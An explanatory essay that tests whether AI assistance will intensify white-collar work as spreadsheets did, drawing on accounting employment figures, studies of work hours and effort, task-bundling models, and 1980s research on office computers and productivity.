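# Whether AI assistance intensifies work in the way spreadsheets did

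## What the comparison claims and how to test it

An electronic spreadsheet is a program that recalculates a table of figures when its user changes one of them. Accountants used to keep such tables on paper, where changing one number meant erasing and re-adding every column that depended on it. That could take a day, the Boston accountant Allen Sneider told the American broadcaster NPR in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*. VisiCalc, the spreadsheet program he bought when it came out in 1979, took seconds. Spreadsheet software replaced many bookkeepers and accounting clerks, but accountants got busier because clients began asking what would happen if they hired more people or charged a little less, and the number of accountants' jobs grew.

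AI assistance now has a similar effect on drafting, coding and analysis. The term covers chatbots, which answer one request at a time, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. People who compare AI with the spreadsheet are claiming more generally that a tool that makes a task easier can leave its users with more to do. People usually trace this idea to the nineteenth-century British economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that total coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

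But "more to do" can mean that the economy needs more accountants. It can also mean that an accountant goes home at eight instead of six, works through lunch, or does the programmer's job as well. Job counts are evidence for the first meaning and for very little else.

### Three rival answers

The expansion answer is that AI will repeat the spreadsheet pattern. In *The Jevons Paradox and Insatiable Humans*, Maksymov (2026), who teaches accounting at Arizona State University, says AI is to accountants now what VisiCalc was to them in 1980, only more powerful. He concedes that the near-term job losses are real and painful, but expects an expansion that firms will miss if they use AI only to cut staff. The technology analyst Benedict Evans reaches a similar conclusion in *Predicting AI job exposure*, with much less confidence. An analyst who needed a week to estimate a company's value from its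 future cash flows, and now needs 30 seconds, will probably make more such estimates. A high score for AI exposure, which measures how far AI could affect an occupation's tasks, might therefore point to more work. Evans also notes that new regulation led to a burst of accountancy hiring, so easier calculation cannot explain all of the growth.

The slack answer is that the saved time may be too small to matter, or that workers may quietly keep it. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed Korean workers in mid-2025 and found that AI cut its users' working time by 3.8%, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. People who saved more time did not report producing more. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours two years after the launch of ChatGPT, even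 though most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbot initiatives. Both studies cover an early stage, when chatbots were much weaker than the agents of late 2026, so they are better evidence about what workers do with small savings than about how large the savings can get.

The comparison with spreadsheets fails if AI replaces workers, because a spreadsheet did only part of an accountant's job and AI would be doing all of it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May 2025 he warned that it could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (Fortune, July 2026). Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, predicting that most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and marketers would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months.

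The historical parallel is with bank tellers. Cash machines automated one of their tasks. From about 2010, mobile banking removed most reasons to visit a branch, and teller employment fell, according to an August article in Fortune (2026). The share of customers who named branches as their main way of banking fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025.

Amodei has since moved part of the way towards expansion. At a press event in May 2026, which Lichtenberg attended, he suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% grows to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. But he added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that the strain may cause disruption. Speed matters because customers need time to find new uses for a cheap service and workers need time to retrain. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think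 tank, examines when the remaining tenth becomes a better job and when it becomes a smaller one that fewer people do.

All three answers could easily be right inside one firm. A partner might take on more clients, a mid-level analyst might finish at three and do no more work that day, and the firm might not hire a trainee.

### Harder, longer, wider

Work intensification means more effort from each worker through a faster pace, fewer pauses or more tasks at once, rather than longer hours. In *It's Been a Hard Day's Night*, the labour economist Francis Green (1999) distinguished "extensive effort", the time a person spends at work, from "intensive effort", how hard the person works during that time. Green calls the gaps between tasks, when body or mind rests, "porosity". *Work intensification and work extensification* (Smith and McBride, 2025) makes the same distinction, using "intensification"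 for pace and "extensification" for hours.

Hours and intensity can move in opposite directions, so average hours alone would have hidden most of the intensification recorded in Britain. By Green's figures, average weekly hours there fell from 37.7 in 1983 to 36.8 in 1998, while surveys and case studies showed people working harder. In one survey series, reported in *Why Has Work Effort Become More Intense?* (Green, 2002), the share of private-sector workers who strongly agreed that their job required them to work very hard rose from 32% in 1992 to 38% in 1997. In the public sector, it rose from 32% to 44%. *Working Still Harder* (Green, Felstead and colleagues, 2022) documents sustained intensification from 2001 to 2017.

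Output is also a poor guide to effort. In Green's 1999 framework, a worker's performance depends on skill as well as effort, and a firm's output depends on how well it organises its people. Tools can also raise output without raising effort, so an accountant who does ten times as many recalculations with VisiCalc may be working less hard. Effort has no natural unit either, so Green asks people how hard they work relative to a social norm. This works as long as the norm stays the same, but if a whole office speeds up together, its members may stop noticing the change.

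Role expansion means that a worker takes on kinds of tasks that someone else used to do or that nobody did. Writers often call this intensification, although it can happen at a relaxed pace and within the same hours. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) reported that AI "intensifies" work. Ye explained in an interview with Laura Counts of the University of California, Berkeley, that this included wider job scope as well as losing pauses and doing tasks in parallel.

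A task bundle is the set of tasks that one job requires the same person to perform. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue that AI's effect on a job depends on the cost of separating the automatable tasks from the rest. If the cost is low, the bundle is weak and the job narrows, but if it is high, AI helps with the work and the person stays. In his newsletter, Silicon Continent, Garicano gives the example of accounting, where recording transactions and reconciling ledgers are easy to hand over, but the accountant also interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit and bears the legal risk.

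This is probably the best reply to the replacement answer, and it depends on institutions as much as on the software's limits. Silicon Continent grants that AI could in principle gain the legal standing to make such decisions. The need for a signature protects an accountant's job only as long as banks and regulators require a human to sign.

Employers can also change which tasks a job includes after they introduce a machine. In the model of *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, automation splits a job in two when the machine has standardised interfaces. It can widen the job when running the machine requires context that the jobholder already has, which is one route to role expansion.

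### Where the saved time can go

Take an analyst who writes reports for a living and gets an AI tool that halves the time each one needs. The reduction is the time savings, whatever the analyst then does with it. There are at least seven possibilities:

- More of the same output: the analyst writes more reports.
- Better output: the same number of reports, with more scenarios or clearer charts.
- New tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard found Danish employers adding work in content generation, AI oversight and AI integration.
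- Checking. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) has the example of AI-generated newsletters that still need a person to check the facts and edit.
- Rest, or on-the-job leisure, which is paid time at work that the worker does not spend working.
- Shorter hours: the analyst goes home.
- Fewer staff. Companies can do "the same thing with less resources", as Amodei put it at the May event, and that leads to layoffs.

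Checking differs from the other items on the list because it directly reduces the time AI saves. If a report that used to take four hours now takes two to draft with AI and two to verify, AI has saved no time. The relevant measure is the time it takes to produce a report that somebody can rely on.

Workers may use the time a tool saves to rest or to improve their work. Rest doesn't show up in output figures or payroll records, and better work barely does, so a tool may save time even if a study finds no change in output or payroll.

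### Ten reports a week

Suppose the analyst used to write ten reports a week at 4 hours each, and a report now takes 2 hours, including checking. The analyst's weekly hours then depend on how many reports people want.

| Reports a week | Hours per report | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10, before AI | 4 | 40 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 |

Demand has to double to keep hours the same. In general, total hours are H = tQ, where t is the time per unit and Q is the quantity. Suppose Q varies as t⁻ᵉ, where e measures how strongly quantity responds when a unit takes less time. Then H varies as t¹⁻ᵉ. When t falls, hours fall if e is below 1, stay the same if e is exactly 1, and rise if e is above 1. In the table, staying at 10 reports means e = 0, going to 20 means e = 1, and going to 25 means e is about 1.3.

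Amodei's remark about the last tenth assumes an e of 1. If AI did 90% of the work, each report would take the analyst 24 minutes, and it would take 100 reports to fill a 40-hour week. If readers wanted only 30, the analyst would have 12 hours of work a week.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the same condition for an industry. Let L be labour and A the output per unit of labour. In a competitive market the price p equals the wage divided by A, so technology that raises A lowers the price. Customers buy the quantity D(p), and producing it takes L = D(p)/A. A rise in A therefore increases employment only if the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity for each 1% fall in price, is above 1.

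Demand for cotton cloth first grew faster than productivity, then fell behind it. Labour productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies more than three times the labour. After demand stopped keeping up, employment fell. Broadwoven textiles employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though trade accounts for some of that loss. Bessen attributes the reversal to a change in the elasticity of demand. While cloth was expensive, people had many uses for it that they could not afford, and each price cut brought some within reach. Once they had the clothes and curtains they wanted, further price cuts led them to buy little extra cloth.

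This makes it hard to predict AI's effects from the spreadsheet record. Accountants' clients in 1980 seem to have had many questions that nobody had been able to afford to answer. The growth in accountants' jobs doesn't show how many such questions remain after more than four decades of cheap answers. Demand inside a firm may also behave differently from demand in a market, since a manager who asks a salaried employee for one more report usually pays nothing extra for it.

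*The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) shows that a worker who gets better at a task spends a larger share of their time on it only if their tasks are substitutes, meaning that more of one can make up for less of another. If every report needs its own client meeting, writing and meetings are complements, and a faster writer spends a smaller share of the week writing. AI that works like extra skill should have the same effect.

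The formula also assumes that a person still spends t hours on each unit. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* treats this as a separate condition, stating that the Jevons paradox predicts more jobs only where demand is elastic and technology cannot easily replace labour. If AI replaces the person entirely, t is zero, so H is zero however many reports people want.

### Total work and work per person

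More total work does not prove that anyone works harder, because the employer can hire. In the 50-hour row, an analyst who works alone has a longer week. But if an employer with four such analysts hires a fifth, the 200 hours of work come to 40 hours each.

Less total work does not prove that anyone's job has become easier, either. Suppose five analysts needed 200 hours a week, or 40 each, to produce 50 reports, and now need only 100. If their employer keeps two of them, each works 50 hours a week.

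Testing the comparison requires measuring the same five things for spreadsheets and for AI: hours, pace, scope, staffing and pay. Hours are the time each person works, not the workday span, which runs from the first recorded activity to the last and includes breaks. A worker who sends one prompt at ten at night has a long span but may have worked a short day. Pace covers speed, pauses and the number of tasks a person keeps going at once. Most of the evidence on pace comes from observation or workers' own accounts. Scope is the range of tasks in the job, so it measures role expansion. Staffing has to include the occupations that lost the task as well as the one that grew, which for spreadsheets means clerks as well as accountants. Pay includes, in particular, wage pass-through, the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay, because writing 25 reports for a bigger salary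 is different from writing 25 for the old salary.

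## Spreadsheets and accounting work after 1979

### From ledger paper to Lotus 1-2-3

A paper spreadsheet was a wide ledger sheet with a row for each kind of expense or revenue and a column for each month or year. The accountant added along every row and down every column, then checked that both sets of totals came to the same grand total. Those totals often went onto a larger master sheet, which then needed correcting too, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*.

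The amount of work depended on what had changed. If the March rent was wrong on a sheet with ten rows of costs and twelve monthly columns, the accountant corrected one cell, its row total, its column total and the grand total. But if a client wanted to see a different interest rate, the accountant had to calculate twelve interest figures, twelve column totals, a row total and the grand total, which made 26 numbers to work out and then check.

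Don Jackson, a Cincinnati accountant with 40 to 50 clients, most of them small businesses, told the journalist Steven Levy how he worked before he used a spreadsheet program (*A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*, 1984). He wrote in light pencil so that he could erase the numbers. If a client's billing procedure assumed 15% interest and the client asked about 18%, he had to redo the whole sheet on a hand calculator, and an employee then checked the results. He said he would spend 20 hours on something that took 15 minutes with a spreadsheet program.

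Dan Bricklin had the idea for VisiCalc in 1978, while he was a student at Harvard Business School. His first prototype had five columns and 20 rows (Power, 2000, *A History of Microcomputer Spreadsheets*). The programmer Bob Frankston then made it faster and fitted it into 20 kilobytes of memory. A cell in VisiCalc could hold a formula that referred to other cells, so the sheet contained the method of calculation as well as the figures.

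Mainframes had run accounting spreadsheets since the 1960s, but the programs were slow and hard to use, and in most companies a manager who wanted a projection had to go through the data-processing department. VisiCalc ran on a desktop computer and had a list price of $250 in 1982.

Lotus 1-2-3 followed in January 1983. It added charts, simple database functions, names for groups of cells, and macros, which replay a series of commands. VisiCalc had already automated the arithmetic, and these features helped automate some of the work of turning it into a report. *The Power of Spreadsheets* (Lacher 1997), an Ohio accountant's guide for the profession, credits Lotus rather than VisiCalc with letting accountants throw away their columnar pads.

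Sales figures also suggest that spreadsheets became widespread with Lotus. VisiCalc sold about 500,000 copies in total, while Levy expected Americans to buy more than a million spreadsheet programs in 1984 alone. Any national effect on accounting work should therefore appear from about 1983 rather than 1979.

With either program, the accountant still had to collect the figures, write the formulas and decide which interest rates were worth testing.

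### How "what if" became part of the job

Allen Sneider, VisiCalc's first registered owner according to NPR's Goldstein, was a partner at the national firm Laventhol & Horwath. Levy describes one of Sneider's clients, who was considering buying an artificial-turf factory for $12 million on behalf of a finance company. Sneider and the client built a model that immediately showed how adding a production line, raising hourly wages or changing the mortgage rate would affect the business. The client didn't buy the factory and instead went into business buying and selling spreadsheet templates.

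Clients like this one asked more questions because answers had become easy to get. Frankston gave Levy another reason. Before spreadsheets, people would have taken a guess, but "now they feel obligated to run the numbers." A manager who once defended a decision with a hunch and a rough total now had to bring a calculation, because everyone knew how easily one could be done. Executives who had made do with quarterly updates began compiling them monthly, weekly or even daily. *Scenarios For Success*, a magazine article from the early spreadsheet years, reported that an advertising client could have new figures within minutes of asking about different circumstances.

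The extra requests almost certainly didn't use up the time saved on arithmetic, because the saving was so large. Jackson's figures imply that a recalculation became 80 times faster, though one man's recollection is thin evidence for that number. An executive who moves from quarterly updates to one every working day asks for about 65 times as many, so even that extreme change would leave the accountant spending slightly less time on recalculation than before. If accountants became busier overall, the extra hours must have gone into other tasks, such as building models, finding data for them and explaining the results to clients.

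Other people used to do some of that work. Levy found junior analysts producing 50-page reports with graphs and charts, without help from secretaries or the data-processing department. This role expansion reached senior staff as well. The chief financial officer of the insurance company Connecticut Mutual wanted information that his experts struggled to provide. He took an Apple and a copy of VisiCalc home for the weekend, and on Monday he showed them how he had got the information himself. The following week they all came to learn VisiCalc.

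By 1997, Lacher was encouraging accountants to forecast sales with regression lines and to build order-tracking systems that had once required a programmer. He also wrote that many accountants made little use of newer spreadsheet features, so his article is better evidence of what advisers wanted accountants to do than of what accountants did.

Other people worked more because they enjoyed it. Theodore Stein, who told Levy the Connecticut Mutual story, worked in the company's data-processing department. He admitted that he kept refining his spreadsheets past the point of diminishing returns, and called it "almost an obsession".

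At least one accountant kept the time he saved. Ezra Gottheil, a product planner at Lotus, told Levy about an accountant who finished a rush job in an hour or two, left it on his desk for two days and then sent it to the client, who praised him for working overtime. The trick depended on the client still thinking in terms of pencil and paper, as Connecticut Mutual's finance chief no longer did after that weekend.

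Spreadsheets also changed what had to be checked. Jackson's employee no longer had to verify the arithmetic, but somebody now had to verify the formulas, which were harder to see. According to *Bringing Design to Software*, the intermediate calculations in a spreadsheet stay hidden unless the user chooses to look at them. In August 1984 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Texas oil and gas company had fired several executives after errors in a spreadsheet model cost it millions of dollars in an acquisition. By 1997 Excel could draw the links between formulas on the screen to help users find such mistakes. It is not known how much of the saved time went into this kind of checking.

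Within five years of VisiCalc's release, accountants, an insurer, a congressional staff member and an estate investor told Levy that people had begun asking for different things. His essay is good evidence of that change but poor evidence on the amount of work, because most of his witnesses were enthusiasts, some made spreadsheets for a living, and none gave him a record of their weekly hours.

### 400,000 fewer clerks and 600,000 more accountants

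The best-known figures on spreadsheets and jobs come from NPR's podcast Planet Money. According to the BBC, Planet Money found that the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980, VisiCalc's first full year on sale. Planet Money does not seem to have published its method. The BBC article does not name the survey behind the figures or the occupations they cover, and the summary of NPR's *Episode 606 Spreadsheets* (2015) contains no job figures.

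The reported loss of clerks is plausible. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) estimates from census data that the number of bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks fell by about 510,000 between 1980 and 2018.

The gain in accountants depends more on when the count stops. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1992) reported about 985,000 jobs for accountants and auditors in 1990. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage*, the country more recently had 1.6 million accountants, 340,000 fewer than five years earlier. That drop is more than half the 600,000 gain Planet Money reported. Companies were complaining at the time that they could not find enough certified accountants, so the smaller headcount did not mean there was less work.

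Even a perfect count could not isolate the effect of spreadsheets. Autor and Thompson list the clerks' routine tasks as recording transactions, reconciling bank statements, identifying discrepancies, and compiling tables and graphs. Spreadsheets help most with the tables and graphs. Accounting software, which records and reconciles transactions, spread over the same decades and probably replaced more of the clerks' work. Evans notes that new regulation led to some of the hiring of accountants. The economy also grew, and more businesses needed accounts.

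Managers and professionals made up more than 60% of net employment growth in the 1990s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Are Managers and Professionals Really Working More?* (2000). Accounting jobs might have grown as part of this wider trend even without VisiCalc.

Planet Money compares one country before and after spreadsheets, with no group that went without them. A difference-in-differences study would need to compare accounting offices that bought the software early with similar offices that bought it late. If spreadsheets did create all 600,000 jobs, that would be evidence of more total work, shared among more people.

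### Why two kinds of clerk fared differently

Autor and Thompson offer a more careful account of the clerks. They start with accounting clerks and with stock and inventory clerks, two occupations that computers changed a great deal. Both did a lot of routine work that software could take over. Autor and Thompson predict opposite fates for the two occupations, whereas a theory based only on how much of a job machines can do would predict similar ones.

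Their model ranks tasks by the expertise they require and makes two assumptions. The first is that expertise is hierarchical, so a worker can do any task at or below their own level and none above it. An accountant can do a filing clerk's work, for example, but the clerk can't do an audit. The second is that tasks are bundled, so everyone in an occupation must do all of its tasks that machines don't, and a worker who can't do one of them produces nothing. Only people who can do the hardest task left to humans can therefore enter the occupation.

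Automation then moves up the ranking, starting with the easiest tasks. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and machines take over the four easiest. The worker now spends a sixth of the week on each remaining task instead of a tenth, produces more, and earns more. People without the expertise for the hardest task still can't enter the occupation. But if machines take over all the tasks that need expertise, the only ones left are those anyone can do, such as packing light boxes or greeting customers, so new workers enter and pay falls.

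For accounting clerks, computers mostly removed the simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left problem-solving that required training. Autor and Thompson therefore expect higher pay and fewer clerks, relative to the average occupation. For inventory clerks, computers removed the harder tasks, such as computing prices, and left counting, stocking and weighing. That should mean lower pay and more clerks. Their estimates for the United States fit both predictions:

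| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In 1980, inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks. The number of accounting clerks then fell by nearly a third, while their pay rose by 39%. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, and their pay fell by 13%.

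Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 occupations, since two could fit it by luck. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained, and rated each task's expertise by its vocabulary, treating rare, field-specific words as a sign of expertise. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with an 18% rise in wages. With the number of tasks held constant, a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with about 5% lower employment. Employment grew in occupations that gained tasks.

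They also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. The results also predicted the later changes in pay and employment. This is stronger evidence because it relies on what the jobs were like before personal computers spread, but it still covers every kind of computerisation, and spreadsheets are only a small part of that.

The model explains the rise in inventory clerks more easily than the fall in accounting clerks. If machines take over the easy tasks and the hardest one remains, everyone who qualified for the job before still qualifies. The occupation can shrink relative to others that are opening up to new workers, but that does not seem enough to explain an outright loss of half a million jobs. Employers may also have added harder tasks to the job, which would have shut some people out, or they may have needed fewer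 clerks.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge in a footnote that falling demand is a plausible alternative, since clerks may have become so productive that they saturated the demand for their output. The model excludes this by assuming that demand is elastic, the same condition under which Bessen's cotton mills added workers. That assumption looks doubtful for bookkeeping, because a company needs to reconcile each bank statement only once and won't pay for more reconciliations just because they are cheaper. "What if" questions are different, since the answer to one tends to suggest another.

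Saturation does not explain the pay, though. If employers only wanted fewer clerks, wages should have fallen, or at least not risen by 39%. Perhaps firms needed less routine bookkeeping and kept the clerks who could handle the difficult cases. Autor and Thompson could not separate raises for people who stayed in an occupation from changes in who worked there. The higher average may therefore be due in large part to lower-paid clerks leaving, and it is weak evidence that computers raised any particular clerk's pay.

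The model also cannot show whether anyone worked harder. Every worker in it supplies exactly one unit of labour before and after automation, so it excludes longer hours and a faster pace by assumption.

### Accountants' hours in the 1980s and 1990s

No study appears to have isolated the effect of spreadsheets on accountants' hours. This is a serious gap, because anyone who says that AI will intensify work as spreadsheets did is assuming that spreadsheets did. Measuring the effect would have required records of working hours in the early 1980s from offices with and without the software. The existing surveys had other purposes.

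In 1997, after more than a decade of spreadsheets, male accountants and auditors in full-time jobs worked about the same hours as other men in full-time jobs. *How hours of work affect occupational earnings* (Hecker, 1998) used a national household survey and found that both groups usually worked an average of 44 hours a week. About 26% of the accountants and auditors worked 45 to 54 hours, and 9% worked 55 or more, compared with 10% of all men in full-time jobs. The figures leave out the self-employed, who tend to work longer, and a single year of data cannot show whether accountants' hours had risen or fallen since 1979.

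Hecker's data also show how averages can mislead. About a third of the male accountants worked more than 44 hours a week, compared with fewer than 8% of bookkeepers (presumably a figure for women, who worked shorter weeks in most occupations). When a firm replaces a bookkeeper with an accountant, the average week in its finance department is likely to get longer even if everyone who stays works the same hours as before.

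In its trend figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts accountants among managers, who worked an average of 43.6 hours a week in 1982, 44.6 in 1989 and 43.9 in 1999. The share of managers and professionals working 49 hours or more rose through the 1980s and then stopped rising. The survey changed in 1994, so the later figures are not quite comparable with the earlier ones.

Long workweeks became more common in the 1980s as spreadsheets spread, but the increase was too widespread for spreadsheets to explain much of it. In *Trends in hours of work since the mid-1970s*, Rones, Ilg and Gardner (1997) found that the share of people working at least 49 hours a week rose in every major occupational group between 1985 and 1993, including transport workers, who had little use for spreadsheets. Hours also rise and fall with the business cycle, and 1982 was a recession year. If spreadsheets lengthened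 accountants' weeks, the effect was too small or too mixed with other influences to stand out in these data.

Work could still have intensified. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that pressure during the working day can increase even when hours remain stable.

Studies of accounting firms describe the working day more directly, but they are small and hard to compare. *A Comparative Study of Stress in Public Accounting* (Pearson, Westcott and Seiler, 1985) surveyed staff in one office of a Big Eight firm, part of the group that then dominated the profession. Of the 240 people approached, 49 answered both in April, during the busy season, and in August, when work was slack. Even in August, the women averaged 6.0 hours of overtime a week and the men 7.3.

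Later, Sweeney and Summers (2002) found that accountants at a national firm worked 49 hours a week before the busy season and about 63 during it. Adding the earlier overtime to a 40-hour week gives 46 or 47 hours, but the difference from 49 is not good evidence that hours rose, because the figures come from different people in different firms. The difference is also much smaller than the seasonal increase of 14 hours a week, which was itself many times the change in managers' average hours over the whole of the 1980s.

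Pearson and colleagues also asked what caused the stress. Out of nine possible sources, both men and women rated time budgets highest, at about 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. They rated overtime at 2.8 and 2.6, respectively. A time budget is the number of hours a firm allows for an assignment, so changing it is one way a firm could turn a faster tool into a faster pace of work. If a firm buys a spreadsheet program and cuts the budget from 20 hours to two, the accountant gains no spare time and may be more rushed than before. If the firm leaves the budget alone, the accountant can let the report sit on the desk for two days, as Gottheil's acquaintance did. Pearson and colleagues did not ask whether the firm had changed its budgets after it bought computers.

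## Office computers and clerical work

Spreadsheets seem to have broadened accountants' work, but other office machines have made jobs narrower. An employer with an expensive machine that does only one task has a reason to keep it running all day and to hire somebody only to operate it. With the typewriter, large companies set up typing pools, rooms of secretaries who typed what other people had drafted.

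Bookkeeping machines may have split the bookkeeper's job in the same way between 1910 and 1950. An employer who bought one could keep an experienced bookkeeper for the difficult entries and hire operators for the rest. *Machines Instead of Clerks* (1987), a history of those decades, connects new technology with the movement of women into bookkeeping. That is consistent with a split, but also with employers hiring women to do the same job for less pay. Historians would need a list of one bookkeeper's tasks before and after the machine arrived to tell whether the job was split.

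The personal computer could be used to type, file, calculate and draw charts, and it was cheap enough to leave unused on a manager's desk for half the day. So employers had much less reason to create a narrow job operating it.

### Managers who did their own typing

*Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2022) reports that the share of American secretaries who used a computer at work rose from 46% in 1984 to 77% in 1989. Word processors were so much faster than typewriters that typing pools disappeared. Managers got the same software, and a manager who drafts a letter on a screen has already typed it and can lay it out and file it in a few more minutes.

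An executive who types a memo instead of dictating it can save time overall and still cost the company more, as the sociologist Paul Attewell pointed out in *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox* (1994). Suppose the executive can type the memo in 30 minutes, or dictate it in 10 minutes to a secretary who then types it in 30. Typing it alone takes 10 fewer minutes of staff time. But if the executive costs $60 an hour and the secretary $15, the memo costs $30 when the executive types it and $17.50 when the secretary does.

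From 1985, Peter Sassone, an economist at Georgia Tech, carried out 20 case studies in departments of five large American corporations, at first to find out whether their new computer systems were worth the money. He used work value analysis, which records how much work people do and the level of skill each task requires. Comparing the level of the task with the level of the employee shows how much of a higher-paid employee's week goes on work that a lower-paid one could do.

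Managers and professionals often spent a large part of their time on administrative or routine work. According to Cal Newport's *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization*, senior marketing staff at one company spent more than a day a week preparing charts and graphs for presentations. Corporate bankers at a large bank spent over a quarter of their time on routine dealings with clients. Sassone found several causes. A major one was that computers let managers and professionals do administrative tasks that had needed support staff, so companies employed fewer support staff. In his 1992 article, he estimated that a typical office could save more than 15% of its payroll, or about $7,400 per employee a year, by hiring more assistants and fewer professionals.

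A hypothetical example shows where a saving of that size could come from. A company employs 20 professionals who earn $60,000 each and spend a quarter of their week on support work. It could get the same work from 15 professionals at the same salary and five assistants at $25,000 each. The payroll would fall from $1.2 million to $1.025 million, a saving of almost 15%.

The example leaves out the work involved in handing over a chart. Somebody has to explain what the chart is for, look at it and send it back when it is wrong. Sassone also got his estimate by comparing typical departments with more specialised ones, whose work may have been easier to divide. So 15% is probably high. His evidence that senior people were doing junior work is stronger than his estimate of what it cost.

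Role expansion can therefore mean taking on more junior work as well as more senior work. The Connecticut Mutual finance chief who built his own VisiCalc model did an analyst's job, and the marketing staff who drew their own charts did an assistant's, though neither case shows that anyone worked longer.

The national figures are roughly consistent with Sassone's findings, though they do not prove that computers were responsible. Laudon and Marr (1995), in *Information Technology and Occupational Structure*, found that managerial and administrative jobs in the United States grew by 84% between 1974 and 1991, while clerical jobs grew by 32% and all jobs by 35%. Over the same years, the federal government, which bought computers very heavily, cut its clerical jobs by 25%, while its technical jobs grew by 45%. But the mix of occupations changed differently in each of the three intensively computerised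 federal agencies that Laudon and Marr examined closely, and they concluded that computers had no consistent effect on it.

### Where the gains went

American businesses spent about $61 billion on computer hardware in 1990, but economists had trouble finding the benefit. Attewell reviewed their attempts. Stephen Roach of Morgan Stanley calculated that white-collar productivity in the service industries grew by only 0.7% a year between 1982 and 1987. Gary Loveman followed 60 American and European manufacturing businesses from 1978 to 1984 and found no productivity gain from computers in most of his models. Paul Osterman's result was more positive. Across 40 industries in the 1970s, he found that each 10% increase in computers went with 1.8% fewer clerical workers for the same output. Several of the studies had only about 40 firms, so they could have missed a real effect.

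Attewell's more useful contribution is a list of ways in which a gain at one desk could disappear before it reached the company's accounts.

Stuart Card and colleagues found that people writing on a word processor made nearly five times as many changes as people writing by hand. Experts judged that fewer than half of the changes to the wording made the text easier to understand, and the finished documents were no better than the handwritten ones. Brian Pentland studied more than a thousand auditors who used laptops at the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority. The auditors said the computers improved their work but did not speed it up. Their case files, however, showed no improvement in quality, and several software features were associated with lower productivity.

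Some people also switched to slower ways of communicating. Speech can be five times as fast as writing or typing, so an email may take longer than the conversation it replaces. People also explain more in writing than in speech. Attewell describes an office where employees emailed colleagues a few yards away because speaking to them counted as an interruption. Nobody had measured how much time such habits added, and they may have been worthwhile because they let the colleague keep working.

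Office workers repeatedly had to spend time learning new software. In a study of 187 firms in the New York area, Attewell found that the software in use was on average only three to four years old. A typist might learn a Wang word processor, then WordStar on a personal computer, then WordPerfect, and each change made much of the earlier knowledge useless. Purchasing managers, who rarely used the programs themselves, tended to choose the ones with the most features.

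The best evidence concerns extra work. Managers in the New York firms compared output under 489 computer applications, such as systems for processing orders or analysing loan risks, with output under the previous technology. Output per worker had risen by an average of 78%, and the volume of work had risen by 76%.

In terms of the formula H = tQ, this puts e at about 0.98, which means the hours needed would have fallen by only about 1%. Of the applications, 19% led to fewer jobs on the task, 20% led to more, and 61% made no difference. The losses came to 1.7% of the firms' employment and the gains to 3%, a net rise of 1.3%. Managers' estimates are rough and the averages hide a lot of variation, so the near-perfect match between 78 and 76 is partly luck. Even so, this is about as direct a test of the spreadsheet argument as anybody made in the 1980s, and it covers ordinary clerical systems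 as well as spreadsheets. It measures total work and does not show how hard each clerk worked.

Much of the new work had little to do with customers. Word processors led to more drafts, and computer-aided design led to more drawings. Sending an email to five extra people took the sender almost no effort, but all five had to read it. In most firms, the people who used the mainframe or the software support did not pay for it, so they had no reason to use less.

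Managers added work of their own. Paul Strassmann estimated that 64% of computing costs went to managerial purposes, such as reports on performance, and the rest to operations. Attewell attributes this to executives who felt they had less control over their companies than outsiders supposed and hoped better numbers would give them more. The number of managers in the United States rose from 7.3 million in 1972 to 14.2 million in 1988. He thinks the growth of information systems explains a significant part of the increase, although he has only case studies to support the link.

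Frankston's remark that people felt obliged to run the numbers also applied far beyond accounting. In several firms that Attewell studied, a manager who wanted a new machine had to submit a spreadsheet model of costs and payoffs, often with pie charts, where an earlier generation might have sent a short memo. Managers spent many hours on these proposals, often at home. This is one of the few cases in this literature in which computers visibly lengthened the working day, partly because the companies required such proposals.

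It is doubtful that the spreadsheet models improved decisions. In a series of experiments, Jeffrey Kottemann, Fred Davis and William Remus gave managers and business students a production-scheduling problem. Some could test alternatives on a Lotus spreadsheet, and others worked unaided. The spreadsheet users made no better decisions, and in some experiments made worse ones, but they believed they had done better, even after the researchers told them about the technique's limits. Other researchers found that "what if" models did help, so the safest conclusion is that users' confidence is a poor guide to the models' value.

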